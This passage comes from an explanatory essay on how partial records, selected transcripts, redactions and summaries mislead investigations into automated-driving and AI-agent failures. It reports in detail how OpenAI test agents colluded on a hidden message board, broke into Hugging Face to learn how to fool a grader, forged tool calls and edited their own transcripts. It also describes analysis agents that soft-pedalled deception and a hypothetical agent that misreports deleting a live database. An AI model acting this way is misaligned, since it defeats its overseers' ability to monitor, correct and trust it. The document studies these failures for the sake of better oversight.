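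- The city's transport, police and fire agencies saw the full video without interruption. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, these officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

Even a complete video may not prompt the right questions. One Cruise executive recalled that an adviser to the mayor noticed the car moving again but asked nothing about the dragging. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging to NHTSA, the DMV or the mayor's office. They expected the video to "speak for itself", so officials had to notice the dragging themselves in one of nine small pictures.

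Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. Forbes made the dragging public on October 6, citing a local politician. The DMV then requested footage from 60 seconds before the contact until the police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car's autonomous driving. That request avoided both kinds of truncation because it started the footage well before the contact and tied its end to an event.

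The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the robotaxi's second movement. Cruise recalled its software in November. Quinn Emanuel wrote in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

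Even the full video could not show why the robotaxi moved. According to Cruise's summary of a review by the engineering firm Exponent, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The summary also lists a contributing map error, which kept the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The early news stories fit the argument about late starts, because they left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi for a collision that the Nissan had started. They also fit the objection to that argument, because the robotaxi did cause further harm by dragging the woman, though the articles blamed it for the collision instead. The case shows that truncation can move blame in both directions, but one crash, with a company defending itself in the press, can't show how often that happens.

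### Who was driving a second before impact

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. If investigators had known only the car's state at impact, they might have concluded that the human was driving in many of these crashes.

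The likely culprit changes several times as the start of the record moves back:

| Start of the record | What it adds | Where suspicion falls |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Autopilot is off | The driver |
| A second or so earlier | Autopilot was in control until just before impact | Autopilot |
| About 8 seconds earlier, the average where video existed | The emergency scene is already visible | The driver, who had time to react |
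| The final minutes | Hands on the wheel, and few alerts from the car | The design of the system that checks the driver's attention |

The last two rows draw partly on forensic data from 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet all had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alerts until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all during the stretch of Autopilot use leading up to the crash. Most of the drivers apparently passed the car's attention check without paying enough attention to avoid a crash. NHTSA observed that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable.

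NHTSA gave no reason for the late disengagements, so the one-second figure does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to make the driver take the blame. A system might release control because it has recognized a problem too late. NHTSA also had enough evidence not to be misled by the disengagements, and it investigated all 16 crashes as involving Autopilot. Its crash-reporting order allows for late disengagement too. According to the report Cruise released, companies must report a crash that causes injury or damage if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash.

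Drivers can also end automatic steering without realizing it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyzes 446 crashes in detail. In 55, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to cancel automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. A record that began after the cancellation would show only the driver steering badly. NHTSA had the earlier data and attributed these crashes to the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design.

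When NHTSA closed the investigation, it placed some of the blame on both drivers and Tesla. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role, and concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances. Tesla had already recalled the cars over those controls. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in all and excluded 131 of them as indeterminate.

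Tesla receives no telemetry from some crashes. NHTSA found that the company gets data only if the car has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged the antenna. Even then, the data come largely from crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices. Across all makes, only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 set off an airbag. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that did not appear in Tesla's telemetry. A count of Autopilot crashes based on this telemetry alone would therefore be too low.

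These gaps make the true crash rate uncertain, but they don't necessarily make Tesla look safer than its competitors. Most other manufacturers relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may have missed even more. NHTSA examined the circumstances of the crashes, including how long the hazard had been visible, and avoided simply comparing report counts.

### Choosing how far back to record

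Nearly all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed, braking and steering from the last moments before a crash. Since 2006, US rules have set the window at five seconds, with two readings per second. NHTSA's rule *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends the window to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten readings per second.

The evidence comes from a study by researchers at Virginia Tech. They first examined real crash records and found that five seconds missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Because those recorders could not show how much more time was needed, the researchers turned to studies that had continuously recorded ordinary people driving. They measured how long the relevant actions lasted:

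| Situation | Window covering half of cases | Window covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash | 4.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Intersection crash | 12.6–15.1 seconds | 16.0–18.6 seconds |
| Leaving the lane or road | 3.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Twenty seconds covers 90% of cases across all three. Intersections account for much of that length, and without them 12.3 seconds would be enough.

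The engineering association SAE International objected that the study measured driver behaviour rather than the causes of crashes, and that the extra seconds would almost always show normal driving. General Motors already recorded eight seconds and considered that more than enough. NHTSA replied that driver error often causes crashes, so investigators need to see what drivers did.

Two of the study's findings are also hard to reconcile. Half of all lane departures lasted 3.2 seconds or less, yet a five-second window missed the start of steering in 88% of road-departure crashes. The 88% may be too high, because the researchers counted the start as missed whenever the wheel was already turned at the five-second mark, which would include a car that was just following a bend. But the lane-departure times come from events in which drivers recovered, and actual crashes may take longer to develop.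 The case for recording more than five seconds looks strong, especially at intersections, but whether to record exactly 20 depends on which crashes investigators most want to explain.

A recorder can miss an action that fits between two readings. If an action starts at a random moment and lasts *d* seconds, and the readings are *T* seconds apart, the chance of missing it is 1 − *d*/*T* when *d* is shorter than *T*. A recorder that takes two readings per second has a 40% chance of missing a 0.3-second tap on the brake, while one that takes ten per second will catch it.

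Together, the changes require 20 times as many readings of each measurement. The recorder holds them in temporary memory and needs enough backup power to save them if the crash cuts the electricity. The law doesn't require cars to have recorders, and some manufacturers warned that they might switch them off if they had to comply too soon, which could have left some cars with no record.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delays the change because of that risk, but keeps the 20-second window and the higher sampling rate. The original deadline was September 2027. Each large manufacturer must now meet both requirements in 25% of its recorder-equipped cars built from September 2028. That share rises each year, reaching 100% for those built from September 2031.

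Vehicle crash recorders are not required to note whether a human or a machine was driving. In 2026 NHTSA declined for now to adopt a standard for recording this, partly because it went beyond the scope of its rule on recorders. A longer recording can still miss the driver's last action. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, NHTSA found that the driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise control speed less than two minutes before impact, probably too early for a 20-second record to capture.

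The 20-second figure doesn't apply to AI agents, whose runs may last minutes or days, but the method behind it could. A company could collect complete records of past failures, measure how long before the damage the earliest relevant event occurred, and choose a window that covers most cases. It would also have to decide what triggers the system to save that window. A car recorder saves its data after a severe enough crash. In the shop's case, the database reported success, so a logger that saved its history only after an error would have saved nothing.

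## How the choice of transcripts shaped an investigation

Selection is the choice of which runs, messages or excerpts reach the investigator. It happens when a logger saves only runs that had an error, and when people search an archive or hand over a file. Even if every selected transcript is complete and accurate, the set can give a wrong idea of how often something happens or why.

Suppose the online shop's agent has done 1,000 database jobs, and a tool returned a warning in 40 of them. The agent stopped to ask in 36 of those and went ahead in the other four, so it ignored warnings 10% of the time. After the accident, an investigator who doesn't know these figures wants to find out whether the agent habitually ignores warnings.

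A random sample gives every job the same chance of inclusion, so the investigator can estimate how often something happens across all 1,000 jobs, with a margin of error. The reasoning in the sampled transcripts also gives an idea of the agent's usual motives. But a random sample of 50 jobs would include only two with a warning, on average, so random sampling is a poor way to study rare events.

If the tools always use the word "warning", a keyword search for it finds all 40 relevant jobs, and the investigator can correctly calculate how often the agent went ahead. A search for deletions that followed a warning finds only the jobs in which the agent went ahead, so an agent that usually stops appears never to stop. Wording also affects what the investigator learns about motive, because a search for one phrasing of a reason misses jobs in which the agent gave the same reason in other words.

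A party with something to gain from an investigation's conclusion may choose transcripts that favor its side. The agent's vendor might hand over transcripts of ten jobs in which the agent stopped, while the shop's lawyer might hand over the four in which it didn't. Genuine excerpts show that something happened or that the agent gave a certain reason at least once, but not how common either is. Excerpts that hurt the party who chose them deserve more weight.

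Redaction is the deliberate removal of content from a record before someone shares or publishes it. If the vendor supplied all 40 transcripts with the agent's reasoning blacked out, the investigator could still count how often the agent went ahead but would have little evidence of why. If redactions are not marked, the reader cannot see where content is missing, which is also the problem when an interested party selects the transcripts.

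### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved all four. The three investigators were Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a known weakness in its assigned program to retrieve a hidden value. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the required way, which they had not intended. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

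The investigators planned one visit to OpenAI and ended up making three, with more transcripts by the end:

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Unclear to the investigators at the time |
| August 5–6 | The same set, about 285 in all | By searching for signs of steps in the intrusion |
| August 15–16 | 1,196, partly overlapping with the earlier set, for a total of about 1,300 | By searching ExploitGym runs from July 7–13 for the message board's address |

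On the first visit, OpenAI also supplied about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. A full copy of about 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts or how much was missing. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of transcripts, but offered to continue with what they had as long as they could describe its limits. OpenAI preferred the second option and said collecting everything would take much more time.

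During the second visit, OpenAI explained that its search terms included Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities the agents had used, and the address of the message board. Searching this way was sensible for finding out how the break-in happened, but it was a poor basis for judging what the agents spent most of their time on, since transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion probably make intrusion look more central than it was. After this visit, Wijk and colleagues had a better idea of how the agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was and warned that they might be missing important events.

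The search for the third set used a simple rule that required no judgement about which transcripts mattered. It covered the two models known to have taken part, an unreleased internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol. This set was much better for studying what happened on the board, but it left out agents that never came across the board. It therefore can't show what share of all agents would have joined in, or how much an impossible task raised the chance that an agent would. The investigators observed that the agents that went looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. To measure the effect of impossible tasks, they would also need to know how many agents with such tasks gave up.

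### What changed with the fuller set

Early accounts gave a simple motive for the attack. The Decoder wrote, after OpenAI's first disclosure, that agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators reached a different conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the hidden values, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them. Most of those who joined the attack wanted to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it. (They were wrong about the grader, which made no such check.)

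This conclusion is based on the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An AI tool read their transcripts and found that 97 had shown interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Stealing answers was therefore a motive, though apparently not the main one. The 100 agents were not a random sample. Those that joined at the peak may have done so because others had, and the ones that started the attack could have had other reasons. The investigators say they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

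*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on their last visit, when they had a much more complete set of transcripts. The article still describes the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers, although the investigators had published a different explanation the day before.

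The fuller set of transcripts also changed the investigators' idea of who was in charge. PHASEONE appeared often in messages, and at first they took it for a phase of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated others. They estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Someone with only the earlier transcripts could have described a coordinated effort without identifying its main coordinator.

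On the third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had altered entries in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and the investigators then designed a new search specifically for it. The discovery may therefore owe as much to a more specific search as to the larger set of transcripts. Each visit also brought more time and better tools, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the additional transcripts.

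The number of transcripts searched mattered for rare behaviour. A search of all 1,300 or so transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents actually alerted anyone. During the first visit, the investigators had checked for several other kinds of behaviour in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. If six transcripts in 1,300 contain a behaviour, a random sample of 30 has about a 13% chance of including at least one of them. An investigator who found none in such a sample could easily conclude that the behaviour never happened.

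### Estimating how much is missing

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the available record contains. It is usually hard to measure, because nobody can count transcripts they have never seen. Here the investigators had a second source, the copy of the message board. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board would match an action in one of them. The method has three steps:

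1. Draw messages at random from the board.
2. Search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.
3. Divide the number of messages found by the number drawn.

The investigators left pieces of files out of the sample. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, and those entries made up about 87% of the board. With them included, a few agents that shared large files would have dominated the sample.

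On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages, of which 15 were about the Hugging Face attack. They traced three of those 15 to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It also narrowed 2,000 random messages to around 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these. Because any search misses some matches, the true share was probably a little higher, and the investigators' summary gives it as roughly 30%. For the final set, the investigators drew 100 new messages on any subject and traced 93 to the exact action.

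Small samples leave a lot of room for chance. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n* messages, Wilson's formula gives a range for the true share:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way contain the true value. For these checks, the formula gives:

| Check | Messages traced | Estimated coverage | 95% range |
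|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier set, attack messages | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% |
| Same messages, more thorough search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Earlier set, OpenAI's larger check | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final set, all subjects | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |

Although the sample was tiny, a result of three out of 15 was enough to suggest that the earlier set contained less than half of the messages about the attack. A result of six out of 15 couldn't support that conclusion, because its range extends to 64%. OpenAI's larger check resolved the question.

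The number rose from three to six because the first search missed three matches, not because of luck in the draw, since the messages were the same. The formula does not account for that kind of error. Another possible bias runs in the opposite direction. The investigators decided whether a message concerned the attack partly by looking at the agents that wrote or read it, which was easier when they had those agents' transcripts. The 15 messages may therefore have come disproportionately from activity the investigators could already see.

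In the final check, the investigators linked six of the remaining seven messages to a likely agent but not to an exact action, and could not place the seventh at all. (Their itemized list adds up to 101, so it may include one message twice.) Some of the six came from periods missing from the agent's transcript, because it ended too early or a reset had erased part of it. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimate that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. The first estimate is based on 99 of 100 messages, for which the formula gives a range of about 95% to just under 100%.

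This check can't detect agents that communicated only in other places, because the messages and the final transcripts came from the same board. The investigators know that agents used other channels, but believe these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. The copy of the board might also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained access that could have let them delete entries. The investigators consider significant deletion unlikely but can't rule it out.

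The method would work in ordinary investigations too. To estimate how many of its agents' transcripts had survived, the shop could pick 100 deletions at random from the database's own log and look for the transcript that recorded each one.

### Who set the terms

The coverage check applied only to the period and subject that OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators examine. That period ran from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates left out the training runs in which agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, as well as a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The investigators saw one transcript from before July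 7, and in it an agent was already discovering a message board, so their evidence starts too late to show how the agents came to use these boards.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

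This choice of questions affects where blame is likely to fall. The investigators concluded that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and there is good evidence for that. But they could examine the test and not the training or the safeguards, so a reader may mistake the test for the main cause. Jackson and Ford list several times when OpenAI could have caught the activity but did not, including a security flag that led a team to related evidence on June 27 and a security incident on July 5 that followed an outage. Both fall within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI should have responded differently. According to The Decoder, METR had called before this investigation for inquiries into the motives behind serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives, ideally led by independent researchers.

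The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators therefore could not replay a run under different conditions, such as with a task that was possible to complete.

The public report also quotes less of the agents' reasoning than the private version, which contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrase. They omitted one passage that wasn't among the thirty because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Excerpts chosen for their importance also can't show how the agents usually reasoned. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the public learned much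 more about the agents' motives from this report than from OpenAI's own, which has almost no verbatim reasoning.

Some redactions make the investigators' calculations impossible to check. For instance, they estimated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They thought the loss of actual activity was smaller, at 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The lower figure agrees with the message tracing, which gives it some support.

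Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts, answered their questions during a busy period and invited them back twice. They took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that these pressures influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

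Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders but argue that the arrangement was inadequate. Three people had six days, and they relied heavily on a model that had taken part in the incident. More fundamentally, a company with a financial interest in the outcome decided who would investigate and what they would see. Cotra, one of the three, agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to volunteer this kind of access. Platformer also describes the access as voluntary, so the realistic alternative in August 2026 may have been no outside investigation.

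The defence is convincing on the completeness of the transcripts. The investigators found that OpenAI's first selection covered only a minority of the attack and said so in a draft. OpenAI confirmed the problem and supplied a much better set. The critics have the better case on scope, because sampling within the agreed dates and questions cannot reveal what lies outside them. The report is therefore much stronger evidence of what agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13 than of why OpenAI's models were inclined to do it or why nobody stopped them sooner.

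### How people judge one-sided evidence

Wijk and colleagues knew that their transcripts had been selected, and they asked for more. Experiments suggest that many people adjust too little for missing evidence, even when they know they have heard only one side.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, gave people descriptions of legal disputes and asked them to predict how a jury would decide. In one dispute, a store had a union representative arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. All participants read the same background. Some then read only one lawyer's arguments, while others read both lawyers' arguments. The arguments added little that a reader couldn't have worked out from the background.

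People who had read only one side's arguments favoured that side, even though they knew the other side's were missing. They were also more confident than people who had read both, perhaps because a single set of arguments makes a more consistent story. Having participants consider the strength of the missing side reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) describes an experiment on readers who did not know that anything was missing. The 1,261 participants read about a school that was running out of water and had to decide whether it should merge with another school. A control group read arguments for both options. The other participants read about half of the information, with arguments that favoured either merging or staying separate.

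The participants who read half of the information judged it about as adequate as the control group judged the full version, and they felt just as competent to decide. Their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read, but they expected most other people to make the same choice. Many of those who later read the other half changed their minds, which suggests that the original error came more from missing information than from stubbornness.

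Neither experiment involved professional investigators, who can ask for more evidence and may have learned to distrust evidence that fits together too neatly. The participants also read short summaries rather than long transcripts. But a person who reads a few chosen excerpts from an AI system's transcripts is in a similar position, because the excerpts make sense by themselves and give few signs of what is missing. The experiments give some reason to expect that person to be overconfident, but not enough to predict by how much. They provide no evidence about AI models that read transcripts, which may make mistakes for different reasons.

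### The excerpted chats in Raine v. OpenAI

Most people see an AI transcript only when someone quotes from it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes from the conversations and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

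In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the complaint had used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. According to OpenAI, the full history shows that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, long before he began using it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when, by the family's account, ChatGPT was still encouraging him. These are the parties' claims, not a court's findings.

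The complaint cites totals as well as excerpts. It states that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. These figures and OpenAI's account of more than 100 referrals to help could all be true, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide and could appear in both sides' counts. Neither side's counts show what ChatGPT wrote next, or whether its responses became better or worse as the danger increased.

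How much the missing context matters depends on the claim. A few genuine and fairly quoted exchanges can show whether ChatGPT ever gave dangerous help, even if it gave many good replies elsewhere. To judge how ChatGPT usually responded, or how much it contributed to the death, a reader needs the conversations in order, along with evidence about the rest of Adam's life that no chat log would contain.

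OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal and said it had limited how much sensitive material it quoted in public. There are good reasons to keep a dead teenager's conversations private. The court could check each side's quotations against the full chats, but other readers had only the passages and totals the two sides had chosen to publish.

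## What summaries and a system's own account leave out

The Raine complaint quotes only part of the conversations, but it quotes ChatGPT verbatim. Many people who judge an AI failure never see the original wording and instead read an account by a colleague, another AI model or the system that failed.

An extract copies part of a record word for word and drops the rest. A paraphrase restates a passage in new words. A third-party summary is a condensed account of a whole run by a person or machine that took no part in it. A self-report is a system's own description of what it did, such as the online shop agent's message telling the engineer that the test database was empty and ready.

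An extract misleads mainly through what it omits, because every word in it is genuine. A paraphrase can also change the meaning, often by making a tentative statement firmer. Someone who summarizes a whole run has to decide what mattered, which leaves room for more kinds of error. All of these sentences could appear in a summary of the shop's accident:

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What happened |
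|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent deleted 48,210 live orders. | It did, but a stale file had labelled the server "test". |
| Overgeneralization | The agent ignores database warnings. | It went ahead after one warning. |
| Lost uncertainty | A warning showed that db-04 was a production server. | The warning mentioned replicas, which some test servers also have. |
| Borrowed point of view | The agent emptied the test database. | It emptied the live database and called it the test database. |
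| Invention | The agent asked the engineer for approval. | It never asked. |

Someone who has only the summary can't tell that the sentence about 48,210 orders is true and the one about approval is false. Even with the transcript open, it can be hard to notice that a summary has adopted the agent's mistaken view, because the agent treats db-04 as the test database throughout. Self-reports are especially prone to this error because the agent still had the wrong server in mind, as it did when it deleted the orders, when it described the job.

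### Notes that lose the questions

*Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared interviewers' notes with audio recordings of 20 interviews in Israel with children in cases of alleged abuse. The notes were meant to be verbatim, but they left out 57% of the interviewers' utterances and 25% of the relevant details that the children gave.

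The missing questions matter because a detail that a child volunteers after an open invitation to talk is usually better evidence than the same detail given in reply to a leading question. Lamb and colleagues sorted the interviewers' prompts into four types, from open invitations to suggestive remarks. The notes linked only 44% of the children's details to the right type. The errors tended to make the prompts look more open than they were, so anyone relying on the notes would think the children had volunteered more than they did.

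The same thing could happen to an AI transcript. Suppose the shop's engineer had typed "the test server is db-04, right?" and the agent had agreed. A summary that keeps only the agent's statement makes the agent look like the source of the wrong address. (In the tests by Chen and colleagues, removing the inputs from a transcript also made the decisive step harder to find.)

The study is small, and its interviewers had to write while they listened. Someone summarizing a stored transcript can go back and check it, so the study's percentages don't apply to transcript summaries. Those summaries might still keep answers and drop questions, since the answers usually seem to be the point of a conversation.

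### Summaries that broaden the conclusion

AI models now write many of the summaries that people read. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles from ten models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than the originals. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

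- It has no quantity, so a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general.
- It is in the present tense, so "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It recommends an action, where the original may only have described a result.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Six models summarized those abstracts both with a plain request and with an explicit request to avoid inaccuracies:

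| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse, but lowering the temperature setting helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, than at 0.7.

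Peters and Chin-Yee also had models summarize 100 full medical articles and compared these summaries with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many.

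A broad conclusion may be correct, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified it. The models date from March 2025 or earlier. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem isn't inherent in machine summaries.

In an incident report, the same changes would turn "the agent went ahead after a warning" into "the agent ignores warnings". The second wording presents a single decision as a habit, which points to a fault in the model more than to the stale file and the vague warning. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test incident reports, though, and the past tense comes more naturally when a text describes a single event.

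Invented content was the bigger problem in the machine summaries of clinical trials that *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined. An annotator scored 51 examples on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). Avoiding unsupported claims scored lowest, averaging 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. One person's scores for 51 examples are only a rough guide, but the gap between the two averages is large.

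### When AI agents read the evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more transcripts than they could read, so they depended on summaries from analysis agents, which are AI agents that search, classify or summarize records for investigators. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with sub-agents, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check this work but found much of it hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out.

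The paper reports that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, several of them false. A search for forged tool calls missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board, so the count of 96 affected transcripts is probably too low.

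One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with the harmless-sounding description "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, which Wijk and colleagues say made its account substantially misleading. The attacker had approval from other agents on a message board, many of whom were taking part in the attack. When Wijk and colleagues asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacker had this approval and, as far as the attacker knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too.

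The investigators saw no outright lie in either account. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A second reader with the same tendency offers little protection against this kind of error.

This weakness affects one of the investigation's more reassuring findings, that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Analysis agents ran the searches behind that finding, and a reader that describes deception charitably will probably report less of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no cases in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. The evidence of forged tool calls is more reliable because a person can check it directly. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

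The investigators reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help. The length of the transcripts supports this. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens of ordinary English, or about 750,000 words, and many of the transcripts were several times that long. Wijk and colleagues also say that better instructions helped somewhat, and that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody had that much time, so the alternative to unreliable reading was to leave most of the transcripts unread. That justifies using analysis agents, but it doesn't make any particular summary trustworthy.

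### Why a shorter record can help

Even a machine that can take in a whole transcript may do better with less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, report that AI models tend to become less accurate at finding the source of a failure as the transcript gets longer. Length may not be the whole reason, since longer runs may also contain harder failures. The researchers therefore provide better evidence with DuoTrace, a filter that shortens a transcript before a model diagnoses it. This allows a comparison on the same failures:

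1. A neural network learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like.
2. The network tries to reconstruct each step of the failed run. A step that it reconstructs badly is unusual and gets a high score.
3. The filter raises the score of any step that is more unusual than the step that led to it.
4. It keeps the top 20% of steps, together with the step that led to each one and the steps that each one directly triggered.
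5. A language model reads these steps in their original wording and order, and names the agent and step responsible.

The final score of a step *v* is *R*(*v*) = *Z*(*v*) + *α* · max(0, *Z*(*v*) − *Z*(*p*)), where *Z* measures how unusual a step is compared with the rest of the run, *p* is the step that led to *v*, and *α* sets how much an increase in *Z* from *p* to *v* adds to the score.

The researchers tried the filter with six diagnostic methods on the 184 failures in Who&When. Four of the methods simply prompt a model, while ECHO and CORRECT add a more structured procedure:

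| Diagnostic method | Responsible agent found, full → filtered | Responsible step found, full → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6% → 62.5% | 16.3% → 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% → 65.3% | 22.3% → 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 53.8% → 65.7% | 31.5% → 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% → 58.1% | 32.6% → 37.0% |
| ECHO | 54.9% → 65.2% | 35.9% → 41.3% |
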